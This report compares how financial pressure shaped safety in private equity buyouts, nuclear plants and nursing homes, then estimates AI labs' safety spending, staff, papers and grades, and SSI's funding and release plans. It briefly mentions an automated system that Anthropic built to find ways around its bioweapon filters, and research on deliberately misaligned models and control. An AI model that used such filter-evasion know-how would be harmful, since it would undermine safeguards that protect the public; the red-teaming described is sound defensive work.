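The opposite move, from the stock market to private ownership, seems to make companies safer. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied listed American companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared each company's workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group, and the improvement began in the second year. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies probably weren't just underreporting injuries.

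The improvement was larger at companies that had faced more short-term pressure, judging by measures such as the number of analysts covering them and how quickly their institutional shareholders traded. An earlier draft by Cohn and colleagues (2018) found no improvement at companies that were already private, and linked the results to relief from market pressure. The later version calls any such conclusion speculative. Executives told the researchers about closer monitoring and a renewed focus on the main business, which could prevent injuries even if the companies' time horizons stayed the same. The funds also chose which companies to buy, and may have preferred those with problems they knew how to fix.

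Cohn and colleagues also found that safety improved less when the buyout involved more debt, as the earlier work on cash shortages would predict. So freedom from quarterly targets may improve safety even when an owner still wants a high return, but heavy borrowing can undo some of the benefit.

### Nuclear plants and nursing homes

Two studies of profit-seeking owners reached opposite results, and the differences between them help explain when financial pressure is dangerous. The first is about nuclear power. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of their reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept any money they saved. Some policymakers feared that these companies would ignore safety.

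Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced much more electricity. Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once built, so every day out of service loses its owner a lot of money. The new owners therefore had a stronger reason to maintain their plants well than utilities that could pass their costs on to customers.

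The improvement is uncertain. Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are noisy. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. They found much smaller effects on unplanned shutdowns, and no statistically significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, so the dispute isn't settled. The safest reading is that the sales did no visible harm to everyday safety. Neither study can measure the chance of a meltdown, and Hausman must assume that a plant with fewer small problems is also less likely to have a catastrophic one.

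*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) found serious harm in a study of 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. The data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients between 2000 and 2017, usually people recovering after hospital treatment. The researchers counted deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it.

A simple before-and-after comparison shows only about 2% more deaths, but it misses most of the effect because the homes admitted healthier patients after the buyouts. Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by using distance as an instrument. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so someone may go to a private-equity home only because it is the closest. Comparing patients by distance showed 11% more deaths. If 15 of every 100 patients would otherwise have died, that means one or two more deaths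 per 100.

The homes cut nursing assistants' hours per patient by 3%. Assistants provide most of the daily care, such as helping patients move and keeping them clean. But the homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the more specialized medical tasks, and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among patients at relatively low risk, who depend more on the assistants. Interest payments also more than tripled, so some money that could have paid for staff went to lenders.

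Distance helps separate the effect of a nursing home from the health of the people who go there, but it doesn't explain why private equity firms bought those homes. The firms chose larger homes in cities and might have had a different effect elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, although it didn't look at deaths. Another they cite found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced a lot of competition and reduced it where they didn't.

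### When financial pressure cuts safety

The two industries differ in how much an accident costs the owner. An unplanned shutdown stops a reactor's income immediately, but a nursing home with too few assistants may lose nothing when a patient dies a month after leaving. Its patients are often old and ill, so a family can't easily tell whether better care would have prevented the death. Gupta and colleagues needed millions of records to detect the pattern.

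The government also pays about three quarters of the average nursing home's revenue, which weakens the link between good care and income. Quality fell mainly at homes that relied more on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Official star ratings fell after the buyouts, but earlier research had found that patients respond weakly to such ratings, if at all, so a home could get worse without losing many customers.

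In nuclear power, however, the regulator probably mattered more than customers did. Customers' knowledge can't have protected safety, because people who buy electricity usually don't know how well a reactor is run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists at least two resident inspectors at every plant and immediate notification of serious events. The commission can also shut down a plant it considers unsafe, which makes the owner lose money before anyone gets hurt. Hausman thinks the good results might disappear under weaker regulation. Nursing homes have inspectors and official standards too, so regulation on its own isn't enough if inspectors miss the harm or an owner can afford the penalty.

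A company in worse financial health has less to lose from an accident. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company. If the company is worth $10 billion, the precaution saves its owners $10 million a year on average, so they should pay for it. If the company's value drops to $2 billion, the saving falls to $2 million, which is less than the precaution costs. The accident might do $100 billion of damage to other people in both cases, but limited liability means the owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

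Companies in trouble may be dangerous because they have little left to lose, as well as because they are short of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study of airlines in which debt affected accidents only when an airline owed more than it owned. Hausman similarly warns that the owner of a nuclear plant facing closure might skip some repairs because the plant has no future profits to protect.

Financial pressure therefore seems most likely to cut safety when a company can't raise money easily, is close to a target, or loses a lot of income by slowing down. The risk of such cuts is greater when the harm is hard to trace or falls on people who can't make the owner pay. Pressure can improve safety when accidents quickly interrupt the owner's income and a regulator can punish unsafe cost-cutting.

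### How well the comparison fits AI labs

Some failures of AI products resemble reactor shutdowns, because customers notice them at once and may leave. Greater revenue pressure might make a commercial lab more careful to prevent them. Other harms, like those in nursing homes, are harder for customers to notice. A model that slightly worsens many users' judgement could stay popular for years, because users wouldn't know how good their judgement would have been without it.

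Neither example fits catastrophes well, because the victims may never have used the product. A factory worker can ask for higher wages to do a dangerous job, and Cohn and Wardlaw think such wages account for a significant part of what injuries cost a company. Bystanders have no similar way to charge an AI lab for putting them at risk. Nuclear power comes closest, because a meltdown would also harm people who never bought the plant's electricity, but Hausman couldn't measure that risk. AI labs also have no regulator comparable to the one Hausman considers essential. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power* (2025) describes how the nuclear regulator still relies on a formal oversight process to ensure that reactors are safe.

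Researchers couldn't easily repeat these studies with AI labs. Rose had data on nearly a thousand airline accidents, still too few for clear answers about separate periods or groups of airlines. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, and they have few recorded accidents. Counting minor incidents would provide more data, but only if labs reported them consistently. Rose found that large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, but couldn't tell whether they had become less safe or were reporting a larger share of their incidents. A lab that improves its monitoring will likewise find more problems, so it could look less safe than a lab that isn't checking.

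The accidents in these studies also had familiar causes, such as worn parts, tired workers and too few nurses. Managers knew what would help and had to decide whether to pay for it. The studies are therefore a reasonable comparison for content filters, security and routine model testing, but a poorer one for alignment research, where nobody yet knows which methods will work on much more capable systems. A lab under pressure might cut alignment research and protect the routine work, as the nursing homes maintained care for their sickest patients.

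A lab without a product has reasons to be both more and less careful than a commercial lab. It loses no sales if it pauses for six months to investigate a dangerous result, but it also has no customers who would leave after an accident. Its staff may still be working towards a target, such as a demonstration meant to persuade investors to provide more money. If the results of Madsen and of Caskey and Ozel apply to AI labs, shortcuts are most likely just before such a demonstration, when the staff are close to meeting their target. And if the money is about to run out, the lab has less to lose from an accident, like a nuclear plant that is about to close.

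## How much AI labs spend on safety, as far as it can be measured

The amount AI labs spend on safety is mostly unknown. The leading labs don't regularly publish it. Some filed for stock-market listings in 2026 and had to release accounts, but company accounts don't normally separate safety from other research. Economists who study airlines and factories can use decades of official accident records, while outsiders studying AI labs have to rely on indirect measures such as staff counts, published papers and expert grades, which often disagree.

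### Money and computing power

The share of its computing power that a lab uses for safety would be one of the most useful figures, because safety experiments compete with product work for the same chips. The leading labs don't report this share. The best-known number is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give safety work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Even if a lab inside a larger company wanted to publish the share of its computing power used for safety, it would have to choose between dividing by its own total and its parent company's. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates how many chips each lab has, describes the difficulty of separating the two in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google and Meta also use AI chips for their main businesses, such as recommending advertisements, and Epoch isn't sure how much of Google DeepMind's computing supports that work. If a lab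 uses 5 units of computing power for safety and 50 in total, while its parent company uses 200 for AI of all kinds, the safety share is 10% of the lab's total but 2.5% of the company's.

The few dollar figures are mostly for research outside the labs, and come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research created by a British government institute. Google DeepMind gives outside safety researchers between $5 million and $15 million a year. Anthropic funds and mentors research fellows for four months at a time. The Future of Life Institute found no grant programme at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese labs it assessed. These sums are small for companies that spend billions of dollars, and they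 are weak evidence of what the labs spend on their own safety research.

In its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI cited a much larger figure, a $25 billion commitment by its non-profit foundation. That money is for curing disease as well as for "technical solutions to AI resilience", so it can't be counted as a safety budget.

### Staff numbers

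For the 2026 index, the institute asked nine labs how many full-time technical staff worked in teams focused mainly on safety research. Five labs returned the survey, but only the Chinese lab Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes.

The number of safety staff Z.ai reported fell by half or more from the 20 to 30 people it reported in 2025, but this may be only because it counted different people. Its 2025 answer included the post-training team, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In 2026 it listed only its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions.

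Journalists have tried to count safety staff from outside. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. An anonymous online summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, lists about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It lists around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. These figures are second-hand, and the summary notes that nobody has audited the count or defined a "safety" role.

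Outside counts can also involve guesswork. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates how many people work in the field. In comments on it, its author described guessing what fraction of staff at non-technical organisations focused on AI safety, and said some of the guesses may have been too high. Counts also depend on whether they include only researchers or also, for example, policy staff and people who investigate misuse.

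### Published research

Safety papers are easier to count than safety staff. The institute's list covers technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. It leaves out work on hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) and the documents that companies release with each model.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
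|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the labs kept up their pace from early 2026, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers in the year, Google DeepMind 17 and OpenAI 12. Small changes in these counts may not mean much, because the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute's staff continued it, perhaps with slightly different judgements. A lab with no papers on the list may still do safety work; Z.ai, for example, has a safety team.

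An earlier count shows how easily such lists miss papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counted safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They first found 61, the figure still on IAPS's web page for the study, and raised the count to 80 after finding errors in their code. Even then, Arthur Conmy reported in a comment on Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024) that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

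The kinds of research in the IAPS count are more informative than the total. Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 papers into categories and considered whether work in each would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Kind of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways to train models on human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Reliability in unusual situations | 10 |
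| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking and honesty | 6 |
| Safety by design, and removing dangerous knowledge | 4 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built to test safety methods | 1 |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human-feedback research has by far the most papers, and it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. Research on safety by design, deliberately misaligned models and interacting AI systems had three papers in total, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies' incentives to work on these areas to grow little. This is roughly what one would expect if customers pay for ordinary reliability but not for protection from catastrophes. The numbers are old, though, and at least one gap has since narrowed. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI staff were mentoring outside researchers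 on both deliberately misaligned models and methods of control.

Some researchers have estimated safety's share of published AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. The study divides credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', under a definition broad enough to include research on bias and on how people use AI products. By contrast, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

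*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to sort the titles of posts and papers on three labs' websites. It found that safety's share of the output had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. Readers pointed out that the analysis hadn't covered a separate website where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear, which is a serious problem for the Anthropic result. Finke acknowledged this and planned a new version.

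Another commenter raised a more basic objection, which applies to every share calculated from publications. Labs keep most of their research on improving language models secret, so their published work overstates safety's share. For example, a lab with 100 projects, ten of them on safety, might publish eight safety papers and 12 others. Safety would make up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If the lab then published only six other papers instead of 12 because of competition, safety's share of its publications would rise to 57%, even though its research hadn't changed.

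Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that labs published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind was holding research back from competitors and had moved from pure research towards running Gemini, Google's main AI model. A lab with no product might also keep its research secret, so publishing little wouldn't show that it neglects safety.

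### What counts as safety work

Most of these disagreements come from how research is classified. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and companies then used it to train models to follow instructions. Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates safety research from research that makes models more capable.

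The definition of safety can easily affect measured safety spending more than any real difference between labs. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 30 work on alignment, 50 on dangerous-capability tests and safeguards, and 120 on training models to follow instructions. Its safety share is 3% if only the first group counts, 8% if the first two count, and 20% if all three do. Computer security is also hard to classify, because stopping thieves from copying a dangerous model protects both the public and the lab's most valuable property.

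Automated research also makes staff counts less informative. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, and then built an automated system to do the same job. It compared the two on eight questions across three generations of filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

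A lab that replaces people with a system like this could employ fewer safety staff and still do more testing. Its spending would move from salaries to computing power, and labs don't break down their spending on computing power by purpose. Conversely, if AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, safety could fall behind while its share of the staff stays the same. Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so staff counts may soon be of little use for measuring investment in safety.

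### Safety frameworks and Anthropic's roadmap

Many labs publish their policies for handling dangerous capabilities, known as safety frameworks. Of the nine labs in the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have one, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral don't.

A framework describes a process that could be cheap or expensive to carry out. In the institute's survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. These answers are hard to compare because a company that promises less can finish sooner. The institute's reviewers also found that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took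 this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

Test reports provide firmer evidence, since a lab has to run the tests before it can describe them. But they don't usually show how much effort went into the testing, and a lab can run a test too late to affect an important decision. OpenAI told the institute that outside experts finished testing its model only after staff across the company had started using it.

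Anthropic's roadmap is more specific than most frameworks because its goals have deadlines. As of 19 October 2026, it listed five:

| Goal | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A policy proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to labs | 15 December 2026 |
| A policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there isn't one | 15 January 2027 |
| A system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 |
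| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for sabotage and theft | 1 January 2027 |
| Most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

All of these are outcomes, and the roadmap doesn't give a budget, a number of staff or an amount of computing power for any of them. Tracking outcomes has advantages, because a lab can waste a large budget, and outsiders can check whether a policy proposal appeared on time. But we can't tell from them whether safety is getting a larger or smaller share of the company's resources.

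According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company had just postponed the first phase of two ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September to use the resources for more basic security work. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved that phase, though it had put off the physical security controls. It finished the automated test of its filters more than two months early.

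Anthropic has retired its roadmap's only dated alignment goal, which was to check its training data systematically against the published principles that describe how its models should behave. It tried this on a sample and stopped doing it routinely because the check turned up nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company is now considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and says it will keep the published principles up to date. Retiring the goal may be sensible, but for now the roadmap has deadlines for security, safeguards and policy and none for alignment research.

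Stein's theory suggests that managers under pressure cut the work that outsiders can't see. If so, Anthropic may be less likely to neglect the five goals on its list, because public deadlines make them visible, but more likely to neglect its other work.

### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's index combines many of these measures. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and how openly companies share information. They graded companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

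The Future of Life Institute's scores for the top three labs have hardly changed since December 2025. Anthropic's went from 2.67 to 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. DeepSeek's score fell from 1.02 to 0.47 and xAI's from 1.17 to 0.65. These declines may partly reflect changes in the assessment rather than worse behaviour, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel. The scores cover evidence only up to 3 June 2026.

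The area closest to this question is "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The experts judged companies against an absolute standard, so a low grade could mean a lab spends too little, or that it spends a lot on a problem nobody knows how to solve.

A company's score on the index also depends on how open it is. The institute admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its practices, and one of the indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. A secretive lab could therefore spend heavily on safety and still get a failing grade.

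The index is also a poor test of insulation's effect because one of its governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure protects safety from the pursuit of profit. A public benefit corporation may therefore get a better overall grade because of its structure, even if the structure has no effect on how it spends its money.

### The call for one third

In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, a group of 25 that included several of the most cited researchers in AI, proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this share as comparable to spending on capabilities.

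The proposal's definition of safety work includes alignment, interpretability, reliability, bias, dangerous-capability testing and defences against AI-assisted attacks. It measures spending on this work as a share of the research budget, which excludes the cost of serving customers. A lab that spends $200 million of a $1 billion research budget on safety would need to spend about $133 million more of that budget on safety to reach the proposed one-third.

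No lab publishes the figure needed to check this, but staff estimates give a rough idea. The four labs in the Bloomberg column have an estimated 373 safety staff, which would be a third of their research staff only if they had about 1,100 researchers, or a tenth of all their employees. Companies whose main work is developing AI almost certainly have more researchers than that, so the safety share of research staff is probably well below a third. The share would be higher under a broader definition of safety, particularly one that included everyone who trains models to follow instructions.

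Safety's share of computing power could differ from its share of staff, since a small team can use a lot of computing power. But even OpenAI's unusually generous pledge was for 20%, which is less than a third. The 16% that Strauss and colleagues found is also less than a third, even though they defined safety broadly and labs publish safety work more readily than capabilities work. All of these measures are poor, but they are all below one third, so the leading labs' safety share very likely is too. The measures can't show how far below it is, or whether insulated labs come closer to one third.

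### What labs have to disclose

The law does little to fill these gaps. California's SB 53 is one of the main American laws on advanced AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to serious incidents. They must update it at least once a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Neither account mentions any duty to disclose safety spending, staff or computing power.

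According to a California State Assembly analysis, only large developers must publish a framework, and the law defines them partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million. A lab with no product falls below that threshold even if it has raised billions. Smaller developers of the most advanced models still have to publish transparency reports, but these describe a model, not the company's budget. Labs that claim to be free of commercial pressure may therefore have to disclose less about safety than their commercial rivals.

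Voluntary agreements also focus on practices. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 pledged to develop frameworks for severe risks, and a G7 reporting scheme collects information on safety and governance. The European Union has a code of practice, and New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The institute compared the EU and state rules with its own indicators, but it still had to ask companies for the size of their safety teams. Only one company gave a number, which suggests that none of these rules had made such figures public by mid-2026.

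### Comparing labs by how insulated they are

The table below lists SSI and the nine labs in the index, starting with those that seem to depend least on earning money from customers soon. The order is a rough judgement, since a lab can be insulated in one way and exposed in another. A dash means there is no public figure. The paper counts cover January 2025 to May 2026, and the staff numbers for OpenAI and xAI come from the second-hand summary of the Bloomberg column.

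| Lab | Main insulation | Safety share of computing power | Safety staff | Safety papers | Published framework | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Investors' money and no product | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Parent company, little need for revenue | – | – | 0 | No | F (0.47) |
| Google DeepMind | Profitable parent company | – | – | 16 | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Profitable main business, founder's votes | – | – | 4 | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
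| Alibaba Cloud | Large parent company | – | – | 3 | No | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Parent company under its founder's control | – | 2–3 | 0 | Yes | F (0.65) |
| Anthropic | Legal mission, but needs revenue | – | – | 28 | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Legal mission, but needs revenue | – | About 200 | 14 | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Z.ai | Little | – | 10+ | 0 | No | D- (0.88) |
| Mistral | Little | – | – | 0 | No | F (0.33) |

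Of the 50 cells for the five indicators, 20 are empty. No lab has a figure for computing power, and only three have one for staff. SSI's row is blank, partly because the index mainly covers companies that have released highly capable models. A lab that releases nothing doesn't get a grade, so the most insulated labs are also the hardest to assess. No public measure supports or contradicts SSI's claim about its priorities.

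The filled cells show no clear link between insulation and safety. Google DeepMind and xAI both have parent companies that pay their bills, but Google DeepMind's grade is near the top and xAI's is near the bottom. Anthropic and Mistral both need customers, and they have the highest and lowest grades. Jensen's theory implies that grades should vary more among insulated labs than among commercial ones, but the grades of the four labs that most need revenue are spread at least as widely as those of the other five. However, nine labs are too few to test the theory, and grades don't measure spending.

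The labs' home countries also complicate the comparison. All three Chinese labs have low grades and no published framework, even though Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have parent companies and Z.ai doesn't. The institute thinks their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory system, under which companies tend to follow government guidance instead of publishing their own policies.

The labs' founding motives seem to fit the data on safety papers better than their funding does. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 safety papers in the institute's count since 2023. Delaney and colleagues point out that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important reason for founding each of the three. Their funding sources differ greatly, so their high share of the papers looks more like a selection effect than an effect of insulation. It isn't proof, because these labs are also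 among the largest and most capable, and a lab with more researchers and better models can publish more safety papers whatever its founders wanted.

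## AI labs with large funding and little or no revenue

SSI publishes no figures on its safety work, but its funding rounds and its founder's interviews are public and give some idea of how insulated it is from revenue pressure. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded for years by its founder's fortune, is a useful comparison because it had similar freedom without a safety mission.

### SSI's money and staff

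When Sutskever announced SSI, he said it wouldn't build any products on the way to superintelligence. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes his explanation of the name, "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Internet companies call their content moderation "trust and safety". SSI's safety work should therefore be mostly about preventing catastrophes, the kind of safety work that paying customers seem least likely to support.

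FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three funding rounds for Safe Superintelligence (SSI): $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Nvidia didn't disclose the amount, but Bloomberg reported that it was $5 billion, according to Verdict. That brings the total to about $8 billion, although Globes puts it at $7 billion. SSI has only about 50 employees, so it has raised at least $140 million per employee. Most of the money is presumably for computing power.

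In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI had nearly as much computing power for research as its rivals, because they use so much of theirs to serve customers. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger labs divide their computing power among many more projects.

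The gap matters because a small lab must spend a much larger share of its research budget on safety to match a big lab's safety spending. If SSI had a research budget of $500 million a year and spent half of it on safety, a lab with a $5 billion research budget could match that $250 million by spending 5%.

Not needing customers didn't protect SSI from competition for its staff. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but Daniel Gross, his co-founder and SSI's chief executive at the time, left for Meta. Patel suggested that Gross probably wouldn't have left if SSI had been making a lot of breakthroughs. Sutskever said the move had let Gross cash out some of his stake soon, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. The refusal is some of the better evidence that Sutskever means what he says about SSI's mission, since it probably cost him a great deal of money. It is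 weaker evidence about safety in particular, because a founder who only wanted to be first to superintelligence might also have refused.

### Second thoughts about releasing nothing

Patel also asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever said "Maybe". He still saw merit in the plan, because companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because it is useful for the world to see powerful AI working rather than just read about it.

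He said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's plans. He expected SSI to release its AI gradually even under the original plan, so the open question was what it would release first.

Patel argued that engineers rarely make things safe just by thinking about them. Aeroplanes crash less often than they used to, and the Linux operating system has fewer easily found bugs, mostly because people used them and fixed the failures they noticed. If AI is similar, a lab with no users has less to learn from. It could spend a large share of its budget on safety and still get less safety from each dollar than a commercial lab.

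This argument is strongest for failures that a company can survive and correct, and weaker for a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe the first time it fails. SSI can also learn from problems that other labs' users discover, although those lessons may not help much if its own systems work very differently, as Sutskever expects.

His forecast may also conflict with investors' schedules. He thought it would take 5 to 20 years, or until some time between 2030 and 2045, to build an AI that learns as well as a human and then surpasses people. A ten-year venture fund that was new when it invested in SSI in 2024 would want its money back by about 2034. The plan to sell nothing fits that schedule only if the AI arrives early in the forecast range. Otherwise, SSI would need revenue or new investors to replace the old ones.

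### The launch that didn't happen

In August 2026 SSI seemed about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides owns part of SSI, said on a podcast that the model would come out that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had access to a new model, which he didn't name, and that it would be the year's most important release. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, connected the two hints and added a rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which means learning new things after training has finished.

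The next day, Globes reported that investors were pressing SSI for progress towards a product. It also reported that experts guessed SSI's model could update itself while reading a document. The experts weren't at all certain that SSI had built a safer model, though some thought this kind of learning might help with safety.

According to FutureSearch, SSI had still released no model, product or paper by the autumn. The site's forecast of the chance that SSI would publish or announce anything in 2026 fell from 38% in August to 8%. It gave a 42% chance that SSI would show the public nothing before the end of 2028, and thought a first release would most likely be a research paper or demonstration. These are one forecaster's estimates, and FutureSearch treated Sutskever's comments to Patel as more recent than they were.

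The August stories are weak evidence about pressure on SSI. Baker and Casado both had a financial interest in excitement about the company, and Globes gave no source for its claim that some investors were pressing Sutskever. If they were, SSI resisted them for at least a few months, which would be consistent with either a well-insulated lab or a model that wasn't ready.

### Investors who sell chips

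NVIDIA (2026) announced that its investment, together with access to its newest chips, would let SSI increase its computing power about tenfold. According to Dina, SSI wrote on the same day that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling".

The investment could shorten SSI's runway. Suppose SSI had been spending $300 million a year, almost all of it on computing. Its first $3 billion would have lasted ten years. If ten times the computing power cost ten times as much, SSI would spend $3 billion a year, and even $8 billion would last less than three years. The terms of the deal are private, but the real increase in cost is probably smaller because newer chips do more work per dollar. Still, a lab that grows this quickly will need to raise money again much sooner than one that stays small.

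A chip supplier that invests in a lab has different interests from a venture fund. Globes expects SSI to repay Nvidia by buying its processors. Suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a lab, the lab spends $4 billion of it on the chipmaker's products, and the chipmaker earns 70 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. The chipmaker gets back $2.8 billion whether or not the lab ever has a product, and it keeps its shares. This overstates the benefit if other customers would have bought the same chips, but the supplier can still wait longer than an investor whose only return comes from the lab's success.

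Nvidia also had a competitive reason to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, so the deal took business from a rival supplier. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also an investor in SSI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, one of the labs that SSI hopes to overtake.

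Money from suppliers may weaken the pressure to sell products while adding pressure to use more computing power. A supplier has no reason to object to safety experiments, which also run on chips, but it does have reason to object if a lab pauses training for six months after a worrying result. There is no public sign that Nvidia has tried to influence SSI's research. But a lab that depends on one company for both money and chips gives that company a lot of potential influence.

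### What is known about SSI's safety share

SSI has never published how much of its money, computing power or staff time goes to safety. The Nvidia announcement describes SSI's goal as a "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, but doesn't separate the work on making it powerful from the work on aligning it.

SSI might find it difficult to give a figure for its safety spending even if it wanted to, because it does safety and capabilities work together. Its founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, commits it to advancing the two in tandem. Sutskever gave Patel a more specific reason why they overlap. He said that current models generalise much worse than people do, so they are bad at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He suggested that alignment may be hard for the same reason, since a model learns human values in a fragile way and may stop following them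 in situations its training didn't cover.

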